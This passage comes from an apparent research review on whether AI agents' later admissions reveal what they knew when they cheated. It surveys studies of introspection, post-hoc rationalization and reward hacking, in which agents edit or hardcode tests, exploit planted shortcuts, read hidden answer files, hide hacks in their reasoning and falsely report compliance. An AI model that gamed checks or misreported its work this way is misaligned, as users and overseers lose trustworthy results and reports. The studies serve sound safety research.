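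Self-attribution bias tends to make an agent judge its own edit favourably, so it cannot explain why the agent admits that the user did not want the test edited. Nor can it explain o3's ten admissions about its kernel. The bias could explain a denial, however. An agent that says the edit was fine may have misunderstood the request, or it may be judging its own work leniently. If it is being lenient, it might condemn the same edit in a new conversation.

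A calculation with invented numbers shows how this affects the evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model would recognize the edit as unwanted if the edit appeared in a user's turn. The table shows how an answer to a follow-up question should change that estimate.

| Chance of admitting if the model would recognize it | Chance of admitting if it would not | Estimate after an admission | Estimate after a denial |
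|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 70% | 10% | 88% | 25% |
| 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| 70% | 40% | 64% | 33% |

Across the first three rows, the bias grows stronger and suppresses more admissions. An admission remains good evidence, but a denial becomes steadily less informative. With the strongest bias, a denial lowers the estimate only from 50% to 40%. These estimates cover what the model can recognize when asked, not what it recognized when it made the edit.

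The last row shows what happens when models often admit to things they do not recognize as wrong. The question can cause this by suggesting that something went wrong. In an experiment on latitudes by Kumaran and colleagues, contrary advice reduced Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify when its first answer was hidden, and about twice as much when it was visible. The same model was both reluctant to abandon a visible choice and too sensitive to disagreement. Which tendency is stronger may depend on how the question is worded. "Did the user want this?" allows a more lenient answer than "Why did you ignore what the user wanted?"

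Some models are also poor at reporting on themselves. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B was unreliable at this, so an admission or denial from such a model needs other evidence to support it. Asking the same question after an honest repair would show how often a model admits to a fault that isn't there.

Models also vary in how they report their own violations. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports of agents that had broken a rule. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied in 12 of 20 runs, and Muse Glimmer 30B did so in 12 of 19. Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did, but they had only 10 and 5 runs, respectively. Nobody had asked the agents about the violation, so the false reports are not quite denials. But a false report stays in the conversation, so when the agent later answers a follow-up question, its context contains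 both the action and its own claim that it complied.

A direct question is sometimes enough to overcome this tendency. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. The models often presented unfinished work as complete, but when asked whether they had followed the instructions in full, they typically said at once that they had not. These observations are informal, and the researcher left open how accessible that knowledge had been to the models while they were working.

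### When the write-up persuades the next reader

Asking the question in a new conversation removes the structure that implies authorship, but the new conversation may still include the write-up that agents usually produce when they finish. According to Redwood Research, separate instances of the same model that were asked to review the work sometimes accepted write-ups describing results the first instance had not achieved. This occasionally happened even when the reviewers had been told to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred.

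In one case, several agents tried to improve a numerical score, and one of them cheated blatantly. Another model then had to merge their approaches and describe how they differed. A careful reader could have found the cheating from the details in its summary, but the model did not clearly point it out, and the researcher wasted time on the merged version. When asked directly, the model immediately said that there had been cheating.

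In an experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, models abandoned correct answers after reading a model-written argument for a wrong one, even though the argument was unattributed and no user pressed them to change. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its correct answers, and the rate ranged from 17.5% for the most stable model to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. These arguments were deliberately misleading. An agent's report may not be, but one that justifies a bad edit could have a similar effect.

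Suppose the coding agent writes in its report that it "updated an outdated expected value" and that all tests now pass. Including this sentence in a fresh query gives the model a reason to think the user would have approved of the edit. If the model then answers that the user wanted the edit, it may be repeating the first instance's justification, even though the answer looks independent because it came from a new conversation.

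A more neutral query would contain the user's request and the change to the file, without the agent's description of the change. Redwood Research found that reviewers described fairly simple work reasonably well when told not to trust existing write-ups, and did even better when told what type of cheating to look for. But such instructions can also bias the answer against the work. One model treated a request to review something for issues as a hint that there was one, and its output repeatedly included questions about where it was.

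Leaving out the write-up can also remove true information, for instance if the expected value was out of date. An experimenter can ask the question with and without the write-up, and check the write-up's factual claims against the files. If the model approves of the edit only after reading the write-up, and the value was never out of date, its approval comes from the first instance's account.

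## Whether the answer recalls the original intention or reconstructs it

An agent that answers "I knew the user wanted the bug fixed" may be remembering, or it may be reading the conversation and working out what an agent in its position would have known. Both can produce the same answer, but only a remembered answer would be evidence of what the agent knew before it made the edit.

### What a model can consult when it answers

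Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. When someone adds a follow-up question, the model draws on the earlier text as follows:

1. Every layer has already turned the activations for each earlier token into a key and a value. The key works roughly like the label on a folder, and the value like its contents.
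2. The software normally keeps these keys and values in memory, so that the model doesn't have to compute them again for every new word.
3. For each new token, a mechanism called attention compares that token with the earlier keys and brings in the values that match best.
4. Information only moves forwards. The activations for a token depend on that token and the text before it, so a later question can't change them.

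The keys and values from just before the edit are therefore still available when someone asks about it. They may contain more than the transcript, which records only the tokens that the software picked. They reflect what the model computed on the way to those tokens, which might include a plan or an option it did not take. If the agent represented the edit as a shortcut that the user would dislike, the stored values could hold a trace of this even if the agent never wrote it down.

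Attention also gives the model access to the transcript, so it can reconstruct the intention by inferring from the request, the error message and the edit what an agent that did this probably had in mind. If the model recalls the intention instead, its answer depends on activations from before the edit that represented what the agent was about to do, or why. Both processes use the same stored keys and values, so the answer alone doesn't show which one happened.

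What is available depends on where the question goes.

| Question | Words in context | Activations from before the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question, nothing removed | The whole episode | The original ones |
| Follow-up question, earlier reasoning dropped | The episode without that reasoning | Partly lost, because the model recomputes everything after the gap |
| Whole transcript pasted into a new conversation | The whole episode | None of the original ones |
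| Fresh query with only the request | The request | None of the original ones |

A conversation can continue the next day on another computer without losing anything, because the same model computes practically the same activations from the same text. Pasting the transcript into a new conversation changes the text that precedes every token, and therefore the activations, so anything a model says in a separate query about what the agent intended has to be a reconstruction.

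### A word that Claude did not choose

One way to tell recall from reconstruction is to change a model's earlier activations without changing the text. If the answer changes, it can't have come from the text alone. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

Lindsey asked Claude to read a sentence, such as one about a clock ticking on a wall, and immediately name the word it thought of. Lindsey then prefilled Claude's answer, writing in a random word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, Claude typically called it an accident, which was correct. It could have worked this out just by reading, since "bread" is an odd response to a sentence about a clock.

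Lindsey then built an internal representation of each word. For "bread", Lindsey recorded Claude's activations when a user asked it to talk about bread, and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. Lindsey added the result to Claude's activations for the sentence before the prefilled word. This left the text unchanged but made Claude's internal state more like that of a model about to talk about bread.

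With this change, Claude more often said that it had meant to say the word. It also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In the "bread" example, it then found its reason bizarre and backed down, but in another example it gave its explanation confidently.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, and measured how often Claude disowned the word. In Claude Opus 4.1, this rate fell significantly when the injection was in a certain range of layers, with the largest drop slightly past the middle of the network. Two controls help explain the drop:

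- Injecting a random other word before the answer tested whether any disturbance would do. Lindsey measured each model's drop against this control or against no injection, whichever had the lower rate to begin with, and the drop remained.
- Injecting the matching word only after the prefilled answer, while Claude was reading the question, did not have a similar effect.

Lindsey also tested whether Claude could still copy out the sentence, to make sure that the injection had not simply overwritten what it read.

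Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 had the largest drops among the Claude models tested, and many of the others had smaller ones. Lindsey compared the models using each one's best combination of layer and injection strength. Choosing the best of many combinations makes a drop look larger than it would in a new test, which matters most for the models with small drops.

### A report can depend on the past and still be false

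The text was the same with and without the injection, so the difference in Claude's answers must come from its internal state before the prefilled word. A model's report about an earlier action can therefore depend on activations from before that action, not only on the transcript.

The explanations were still false, because Claude had not chosen the word and the train of thought it described had not led to it. Claude based its answer on the altered state, then made up a history to fit that state.

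Lindsey suggests that the model may check whether the word is consistent with what its earlier activations had made likely. The model could use such a check to answer "Did you mean to say that?" without having stored any reason for saying the word. In the running example, the check might let the agent correctly report that it meant to edit the test, but it would not show whether the agent was thinking about the user at the time.

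The activations were also artificial. Training never includes injected concepts, and a representation built this way may also carry unintended meanings. Lindsey used only one or a few prompts per experiment. The result shows that Claude can use its earlier states when it reports on itself, but not how often it does so in ordinary conversation, where nobody has strengthened those states.

In a related test, Lindsey told Claude that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. An answer counted as a success only if Claude first said it had noticed something and then named the right concept. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, even at the best layer and injection strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The prefill test worked best at a different layer and probably relies on a different mechanism, so the 20%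 figure doesn't apply to it. Still, the result suggests that a model's access to its own states is inconsistent.

### When the model makes the comparison

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied when a model compares its answer with its earlier state. They gave Llama-3.1-70B an open request, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and supplied the first words of the answer, such as "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether someone had prefilled its answer. In five subject areas where it was good at noticing prefills, it gave the correct verdict a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

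The researchers then replaced the stored keys and values for the user's message with those from a request that specifically asked about haggis. The probability of the "prefilled" verdict fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The replacement worked even when they made it after the answer was finished, just before the model assessed it. So the model determined whether the opening was its own when it had to report, rather than while it was answering.

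G. and Lindsey read the result as a comparison between the answer and an intention stored with the user's words. A simpler reading is that the model may have used the altered request and not a plan of its own. The swap also changes which request the model retrieves from earlier in the conversation, and "Haggis is" is a natural way to start an answer if the user asked about haggis. The difference matters for a follow-up question about a user's wishes, because a stored plan is evidence about the agent and not a record of the request. The tests also used simple prompts and a single older model, with none of the tool outputs and file contents that fill an agent's context.

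### How much the wording of the question matters

Two other studies in 2026 followed up Lindsey's test for injected concepts. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while the model computed the keys and values for the first exchange of a conversation. The injection was removed before the model was asked about it, so the model had to rely on what remained in the stored keys and values. This resembles a follow-up question more closely than a test in which the injection continues during the answer does.

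When simply asked whether there had been an injection, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so it seemed unable to tell. The model was then given a document that explained how a transformer can access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection and was only 0.8% without one.

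The same document did not help every model. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% without it to 37.9% with it, where guessing gives 50%. A score below 50% means that the model was more likely to report an injection when there hadn't been one than when there had. Qwen2.5-Coder did best, at 84%, when meaningless filler text came before a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient. Better information alone therefore doesn't explain the effect.

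Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also translated the activations in Qwen2.5-Coder's intermediate layers into word probabilities. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% in some of the late layers, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. These layers contained information about the model's earlier state that its answer did not reflect. If the same can happen with real intentions, an agent that says it had nothing particular in mind may still contain information about what it intended, and a differently worded question might bring it out.

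A reworded question can also produce more false reports, so a rise in "yes" answers means little unless it is compared with the rate in conversations without an injection. When a poetic text replaced the explanatory document, the model gave "yes" a probability of 47% even without an injection. Injections hardly changed its answers to ordinary factual questions, but they raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, "yes" rose more on these questions than on the question about injections.

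### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models can detect an injection without identifying its content. They tested 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6 to 53.9% of its usable answers but named the right concept in only 1.3 to 13.9%.

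Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant words rather than near misses, such as "ocean" for "river", which one would expect if they had partial access to the content. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice something unusual and then guess what it was. They propose that when a model does name the right concept, it does so because the injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept anyway.

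Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found contrary evidence. In one version of their test, the model had to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. They could read the right choice from a late layer 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread. These figures came from the most favourable of 24 combinations of wording and document. Lederman and Mahowald object that the test does not clearly separate recognizing a concept from being more inclined to mention it. In their own experiments, Qwen named the right concept much less often when the injection stopped before it began to answer. The two studies also used different models and prompts, and the disagreement is unresolved.

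Lederman and Mahowald's controls also give reason for caution about the detection results. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it distinguished the two, it claimed in 29% of cases to feel as though it had hands. Some of its reports therefore came from a general tendency to agree with strange suggestions. However, at the layers where its answers about itself and the other model differed, it reported injections into itself more often than it agreed to any of the control questions.

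If they are right, an agent could detect that something was wrong with its edit without being able to tell what. Its admission would then draw on its earlier state, but the reason it gave would be a plausible guess, like "apple". For a coding agent caught editing a test, the obvious guess is that it wanted the tests to pass.

### Clues from the transcript

Other experiments suggest that models often rely on the transcript when they report on earlier turns. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026) inserted text into models' earlier turns and then asked the models whether they had written all of it themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 55 to 68%, where guessing gives 50%. It never denied writing unaltered text, but it missed most of the insertions. When asked a question designed to draw out more, it caught 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

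In longer programming tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had succeeded. Success doesn't show who did the work, so these models seem to have judged partly by whether the result matched what they would expect of themselves or reflected well on them. Software had also accidentally left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it had not written those messages. Removing the tags substantially changed how often models claimed the messages, though a model that remembered writing a message would not need such clues.

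In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) tested whether models notice when someone misreports their choice. Fifteen models each chose the better of two responses. The experimenter then calmly thanked them for preferring the other one and asked what made it stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 called one response unhelpful and repetitive. The experimenter then falsely told it that it had preferred that response. Although its original choice and reasons were still in the conversation, it confidently explained that the response was stronger because it directly addressed what the user had asked for. This was the only such case in 100, so it shows that this can happen but not that it is typical.

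Wu also ran a version in which the models first gave only a label, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false statement rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though the label was still in context. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, while six continued to catch nearly every false statement. Wu concludes that some models detect the swap by matching it against the text of their earlier reasons. That is the most likely explanation for DeepSeek-R1, but a model that doesn't write out its reasons may also compute less about its choice, which would leave less for it to recall.

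### Explanations compared with a known cause

A post-hoc rationalization is an explanation, made up after an action, that does not describe what caused the action. People give such explanations too. Wu recounts an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none of them mentioned its position, and they described differences in quality that did not exist.

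To test a model in the same way, researchers need an action whose cause they already know. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) created such a cause by adding a sentence before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions, stating that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. Comparing answers with and without this sentence showed that it made three small models choose the named option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, from a baseline of about 22%.

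The models then had to explain their answers in a separate turn. Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to the expert in 6.4% of its explanations, and the other three models did so in at most 1.8%. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 16.7% of cases where it had not followed the hint but in only 3.1% of cases where it had, even though the hint had probably decided those answers.

The sentence about the expert was still in the models' context, and even an outsider reading the transcript carefully would probably have suspected that it influenced the answers. Reconstruction can therefore go wrong even when all the evidence is available, perhaps because an explanation of an answer normally gives reasons why the answer is right. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, the explanations stopped after 48 tokens, and the Qwen models had their reasoning switched off. Larger models with more room to explain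 might have mentioned the expert more often.

A cause that an explanation leaves out might still have shaped it, so the omission doesn't prove that the model had no access to the cause. Eftekharizadeh looked for such an influence by editing the models' activations. In the most promising case, the edits affected how the explanation would begin, but edits based on scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of the same effect. A fourth model passed one version of the test, although the edits being compared were unequal in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that nobody has yet established that these explanations reuse what caused the answer, but doesn't rule out that they can.

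A model may also name the right cause without remembering it. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models judged which answer a 17-year-old had written and explained their judgment after learning the truth. One unusually self-critical model mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations. It named this bias more fluently than the other models and was also the most influenced by it. Its diagnosis may well have been right, but it already knew that its answer was wrong, and anyone who knew that could have suggested stereotypes as the reason. It began 108 of the 114 explanations by thanking the user, which looks more like a learned response to correction than an examination of what had happened.

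Larger models seem to be better at explaining themselves. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text in a way that would change their own decision about it. Larger models succeeded more often, so they identified more accurately what their decisions depended on. Prompting could also make the edits look more like human explanations while making them less accurate. The study warns against treating such explanations as direct access to a model's reasoning. Success at this task also doesn't require recall, because a model that can predict how it would respond to a text can find a suitable edit without using anything from its first decision.

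### True about the user, false about the past

An agent that says "I knew the user wanted the bug fixed" is claiming both that the user wanted this and that it knew so before it edited the test. Anyone can check the first claim against the request, but the request can't confirm the second. A model that reconstructs its answer will usually get the first claim right, because the request is in its context, but it may say "I knew" only because people normally talk that way. A person who can say what a colleague asked for an hour ago usually knew it during that hour. A model can reread the request every time it answers, so its ability to state the request now is much weaker evidence about what it had in mind earlier.

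In the earlier example, the agent thought the expected value was out of date, and the software later dropped the reasoning that showed this. When the model is asked why it changed the test, its context contains a request to fix a bug, an edited test and a question that sounds like a complaint. It replies, "I knew you wanted the bug fixed, but I took a shortcut." The reply is right about what the user wanted, but the confession is false, and the dropped reasoning was the only text that could have corrected it.

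Even the claim about the user is not completely reliable. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) found that models with an altered internal state could misreport a request that was still in the conversation, and sometimes invented a correction by the user to explain the mismatch.

Lindsey's definition of introspection helps identify what the false confession lacks. A report must be accurate and must depend on the internal state it describes, and this dependence must not run through the model's earlier output. If the agent in another run had known what the user wanted, the same sentence would be accurate. But it would still fail the second condition if the model would have written it regardless of its earlier state.

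Researchers could compare the agent with a different model of similar ability to test whether the agent's answers contain anything beyond a reading of the transcript. They would collect many episodes with independent evidence of what the agent knew, such as reasoning that they saved but kept out of its context. Both models would then read each transcript and answer whether the agent knew what the user wanted before it acted. If the agent is right no more often than the other model, there is no sign that the agent has private access to its past. The other model can't be a second copy of the agent, because a copy would compute practically the same activations from the same transcript and so have the same access to them.

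## Evidence from before and during the action

The reasoning an agent wrote before it edited the test can show what it knew, without anyone asking it later. If the reasoning is missing or doesn't mention the user, an experimenter can stop a copy of the episode before the edit and ask the agent what the user wanted. Someone with access to the model's internals can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from the model's activations.

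### What cheating agents wrote in their reasoning

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, which applies theories of crime to AI agents, tested seven models on 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, a function had to recognize palindromes regardless of case and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The instructions required agents to follow the specification and not to change the test file, but they also made passing all the tests the condition for acceptance.

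An episode counted as cheating if the agent edited the test file or submitted code that passed the contradictory test. Two Claude models did not cheat in any of their 240 episodes. The other five models cheated in 467 of their 600 episodes.

Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, then judged the reasoning, final code and final report from each of the 467 episodes. They did not see which model had produced the episode. The study counted a feature only if both judges found it.

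| Model | Cheating episodes | Reasoning recognized the conflict | Reasoning called the approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating | Report clearly explained the conflict | Recognized the conflict but did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 91 | 32 | 19 | 32 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 82 | 29 | 30 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 78 | 33 | 23 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 120 | 20 | 0 | 98 |
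| Kimi K3 | 83 | 83 | 47 | 70 | 0 |
| All five | 467 | 454 (97%) | 161 (34%) | 142 (30%) | 159 (34%) |

The last column covers reports that either left out the conflict or presented the code as following the specification. Many other reports hinted at the conflict. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a function to convert temperatures, and a test wrongly expected 100°C to equal 210°F. In its reasoning, the model considered a trick that "feels like cheating". In its report, it told the user that the function preserved the test suite's "calibration expectation".

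The two judges agreed well on whether the reasoning recognized the conflict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But the researchers designed this analysis after reading the transcripts, and no human checked the coding. GPT-5.6 and Gemini return only summaries of their reasoning, so their counts in the two reasoning columns are probably too low.

The judges read all of an agent's reasoning but did not record whether it recognized the conflict before or after writing the offending code. Recognition must usually have come first, because an agent can hardly write a special case for one test without noticing that the test requires something different. The order is less certain for the 161 episodes in which the agent called its approach a hack, because it could have said this while reviewing finished code.

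An agent could also see that a test contradicted the specification without knowing what the user wanted, because it might think the user cared more about the test. One DeepSeek agent reasoned that the tests were "the source of truth" because it could not modify them. A Qwen agent edited the test file, which the instructions forbade, and reasoned that a human auditor would understand why the fix was necessary. This is evidence that it expected approval, at least from the auditor.

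The researchers later added guidance saying that the specification took priority, that the agent should leave a test failing if it contradicted the specification, and that it was acceptable to report the conflict. No agent cheated in any of the 280 episodes with this guidance. In the matching episodes without it, the five models that cheated did so 88% of the time. Some agents may not have known which instruction mattered more, and learned this from the guidance. Others may have known but needed permission to submit work that failed a test. Because the guidance provided both the information and the permission, the results don't show how much each contributed.

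The 161 episodes are better evidence that agents knew the user would object, although "hardcoding" describes the agent's method and can be a neutral term for a programming technique. A trace containing "the user wants the specification followed, but I'll do this anyway" would be more direct evidence.

### Recognizing a shortcut without objecting to it

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on tasks where a shortcut was available but optional. The agents had to improve a program that makes predictions from a table of data. Each dataset contained a planted shortcut that improved the score on a public test set but not on a hidden one.

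In one dataset, several rows came from each of many entities, such as users or devices. The value to predict was

value = part predictable from the features + offset for the entity + noise

The offsets were unrelated to the features, but the same entities appeared in the training data and the public test set, so an agent could average an entity's known values and reuse the result. The hidden set contained only new entities, which had no known values to average.

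Two language models judged 57.1% of the runs to be reward hacking on average, and they agreed on 681 runs. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified what the agents had written in those runs.

| What the agent's writing showed | Runs | Share of 681 |
|---|---|---|
| It identified the shortcut and presented it as a success | 291 | 42.7% |
| It explicitly questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
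| It only discussed overfitting or generalization | 225 | 33.0% |
| It showed no awareness of a problem | 46 | 6.8% |
| There was no usable text | 6 | 0.9% |

The agent identified the shortcut or questioned its validity in 404 runs (59.3%), counting the first two rows together. Only the 113 runs in the second row suggest that the agent saw a reason for the user to object. An agent that presented the lookup as a success knew how its program worked, but may have believed the user wanted this. Using a known customer's past values to predict the next one is an ordinary technique, and the instructions described the goal as simply getting the lowest error.

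The split varied widely between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a success in 77.9% of its hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 43.2% and 34.7%. A single model classified the runs, and the classification did not separate what agents wrote before settling on the shortcut from what they wrote afterwards.

In half the runs, the prompt also stressed validity, telling agents not to count an improvement as a success if it seemed to depend on leakage, duplication, entity overlap or similar shortcuts. The hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, with its rate falling from 62.2% to 37.8%. As with METR's added instructions to o3, agents that hacked anyway had the relevant instruction in their context before they acted, so their hacking is hard to explain as ignorance of what the user wanted.

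The prompt had a clearer effect on what agents wrote. Prasad and colleagues paired runs on the same data with and without the validity instructions, and found 282 pairs in which the agent hacked both times. In the 238 pairs with usable classifications for both runs, the share of runs that presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% without the instructions to 36.6% with them, and the share that questioned its validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. So what agents write about a hack depends partly on whether the prompt mentions validity.

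### Repeating the same hack

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* that when an agent uses a shortcut repeatedly, it becomes less plausible that the agent found it by accident or doesn't understand it. They had models play text games with access to a simulated file system, where they had planted opportunities to cheat. In the word-guessing game Wordle, for instance, one file contained the secret word. Software recorded every time a model opened the file, so nobody had to judge whether a hack had taken place.

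Three models played 20 series of ten Wordle games each, with the earlier games still in context. A model often played several games before its first hack, and after that it almost always hacked again. Roth and colleagues take this as a sign of deliberate exploitation, and support it with excerpts from the models' reasoning. For example, o3 wrote that it could "cheat by making direct moves" in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a larger disc may not sit on a smaller one.

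Repetition is good evidence that a model understands how a hack works, but weaker evidence that it knows the user would object. The standard prompt told models that they had access to the user's files and did not forbid reading any of them. A model that took this as permission would open the file again in every game. The first hack also stays in context as an example of what works, and models tend to continue such patterns. Selection may also explain part of the rise, because series that contain one hack come disproportionately from models that hack often.

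Roth and colleagues acknowledge that intent is sometimes impossible to determine, since an agent may open a file out of curiosity. When the prompt forbade hacks and unintended behaviour, models hacked less but did not stop.

Sometimes the reasoning shows a model applying a rule to one shortcut and not to another. Roth and colleagues had also planted a bug in Wordle that completed short guesses with letters from the secret word. In one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the bug and decided not to use it because that would break the rules, but then started looking for where the game stored the secret word. The trace shows that the rules were accessible to the model and affected at least one of its choices, but not whether the model thought searching the files was allowed.

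If the coding agent changed the expected values in five tests during one run, that would rule out a slip. But it could have believed all five times that the values were out of date.

### When the reasoning does not mention the user

If the agent wrote "the user wants the bug fixed" in its reasoning just before the edit, the knowledge was accessible at that point, because the agent had just produced it without being asked. Researchers often warn that a reasoning trace may not describe what caused an answer. The trace therefore may not show whether the agent used the knowledge, but it still shows that the agent could produce it.

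A trace that doesn't mention the user's wishes is much weaker evidence in the other direction, because agents often leave out things they could have written. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts and found that 28% of the hacks had no explicit rationale in the reasoning. A stated rationale could also be uninformative about what the user wanted. A DeepSeek model that invented the results of a machine learning experiment described this as prioritizing a valid submission under time constraints.

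Omissions were more common in some models trained on a test system with loopholes. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that two Qwen models hid or disguised about 30% of their confirmed hacks in their reasoning, while a Llama and a Gemma model did so for nearly 100%. Nothing in the training rewarded concealment. In a related experiment, one of the Qwen models could still identify the techniques as reward hacks when asked, but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

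A rough calculation shows the difference in strength. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the user's wish was accessible to the agent, and that an agent with access writes it down a third of the time. An agent without access never does. If the trace states the wish, the probability of access rises to 100%. If it doesn't, the probability is

(2/3 × 0.5) ÷ (2/3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.4

A reasoning trace that doesn't mention the point lowers the estimate only from 50% to 40%. This would be stronger evidence if the model were known to write down nearly everything it considers, and weaker if the developer provided only a summary of the reasoning.

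### Stopping the episode to ask

When the agent's reasoning doesn't mention what the user wanted, a mid-episode question can test whether the agent could have stated it before acting. The grid experiments by Okcu and colleagues, where the right answers are known, show what such a test involves.

The model was gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. It had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At every step, it received a text picture of the whole grid and no record of its earlier moves. It then wrote its reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 200 runs with 3,194 decisions.

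For some decisions, the researchers cut the reasoning off at many intermediate points and asked a copy of the model a question at each one, such as whether the cell to the agent's left was a wall. They also made the model choose a move at intermediate points to see which one it currently preferred. Asking a copy matters because even a short addition can change what the model does next. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was the correct move, the preferred move switched in at least 62.5% of cases, and in all cases where the model was less sure of its eventual move. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases.

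In three decisions, the model tried to walk into a wall. When the researchers asked it about the same grid, with varying amounts of its original reasoning but without the final move, it correctly answered that the direction was blocked. All three came from a set of 13 decisions that the researchers had assembled to examine failures, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Results from a larger set of questions support the same conclusion. The model's preferred move changed 682 times while it reasoned, but at least one of its answers about its surroundings became correct or incorrect in only 14 of these cases. It switched from a best possible move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six of its answers about the walls, the key and the door remained correct.

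However, as Okcu and colleagues point out, the question about the wall draws attention to the cell that matters, which the model may never have checked while choosing its move. They also compared the model's answers on 15 grids with those of probes that read the activations from the end of its original reasoning. When asked directly, the model was right about all the neighbouring walls. The probes were right 73% of the time for the cell on the left and 93% for the other three directions. Imperfect probes may explain the difference, but it could also arise because the question made the model work out something it had not worked out before.

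A mid-episode question to the coding agent has the same weakness. "Does the user want the bug fixed or the test changed?" introduces a choice that the agent may not have been considering. A correct answer shows that the agent can still tell the two apart when asked, despite the files and failed attempts in its context, but not whether it would have made the distinction without being asked. A vaguer question, such as what the agent is trying to achieve, reveals less, but a vague answer to it would be hard to interpret.

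A single answer can also be unreliable, and a wrong one could easily be taken as evidence that the model lacks the information. On 33 grids chosen to study failures, the model's most likely answer about whether the key was in a neighbouring cell was right 67.4% of the time. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers to each question raised accuracy to 97%.

The time between the question and the action also matters. In half of the decisions, the model's preferred move had stopped changing by about the middle of its reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence where the model committed to its final move, and the preference had nearly always settled before that sentence, typically by 523 tokens. If coding agents behave similarly, a remark about the user near the end of the reasoning may come before the edit but after the agent has chosen it.

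Prasad and colleagues tested something close to asking a question mid-episode and keeping it in the episode. Agents had to label every experiment valid, invalid or uncertain, with a short reason, and could not keep any they labeled invalid. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, 40 of 71 involved hacking, compared with 35 of 63 without this requirement. Having to judge the method before submitting it made no visible difference, although the comparison was small. The hacking rates don't show whether agents labeled their shortcuts valid or ignored their own labels.

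### Comparing an action with a decoded belief

A probe is a classifier that reads activations from the original run. It adds no text, so it avoids the problem of prompting. To train one, researchers collect activations from many situations where they know the correct answer, such as the agent's position on the grid. The probe learns which activation patterns go with which answer, and the researchers then test it on situations it hasn't seen.

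Okcu and colleagues trained probes for the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together, these give a probability for every possible state of the game, which the researchers treat as the model's belief. They also estimated how much the model values each state from the moves it tends to make. They could then measure how far a move falls short of the best one available under that belief:

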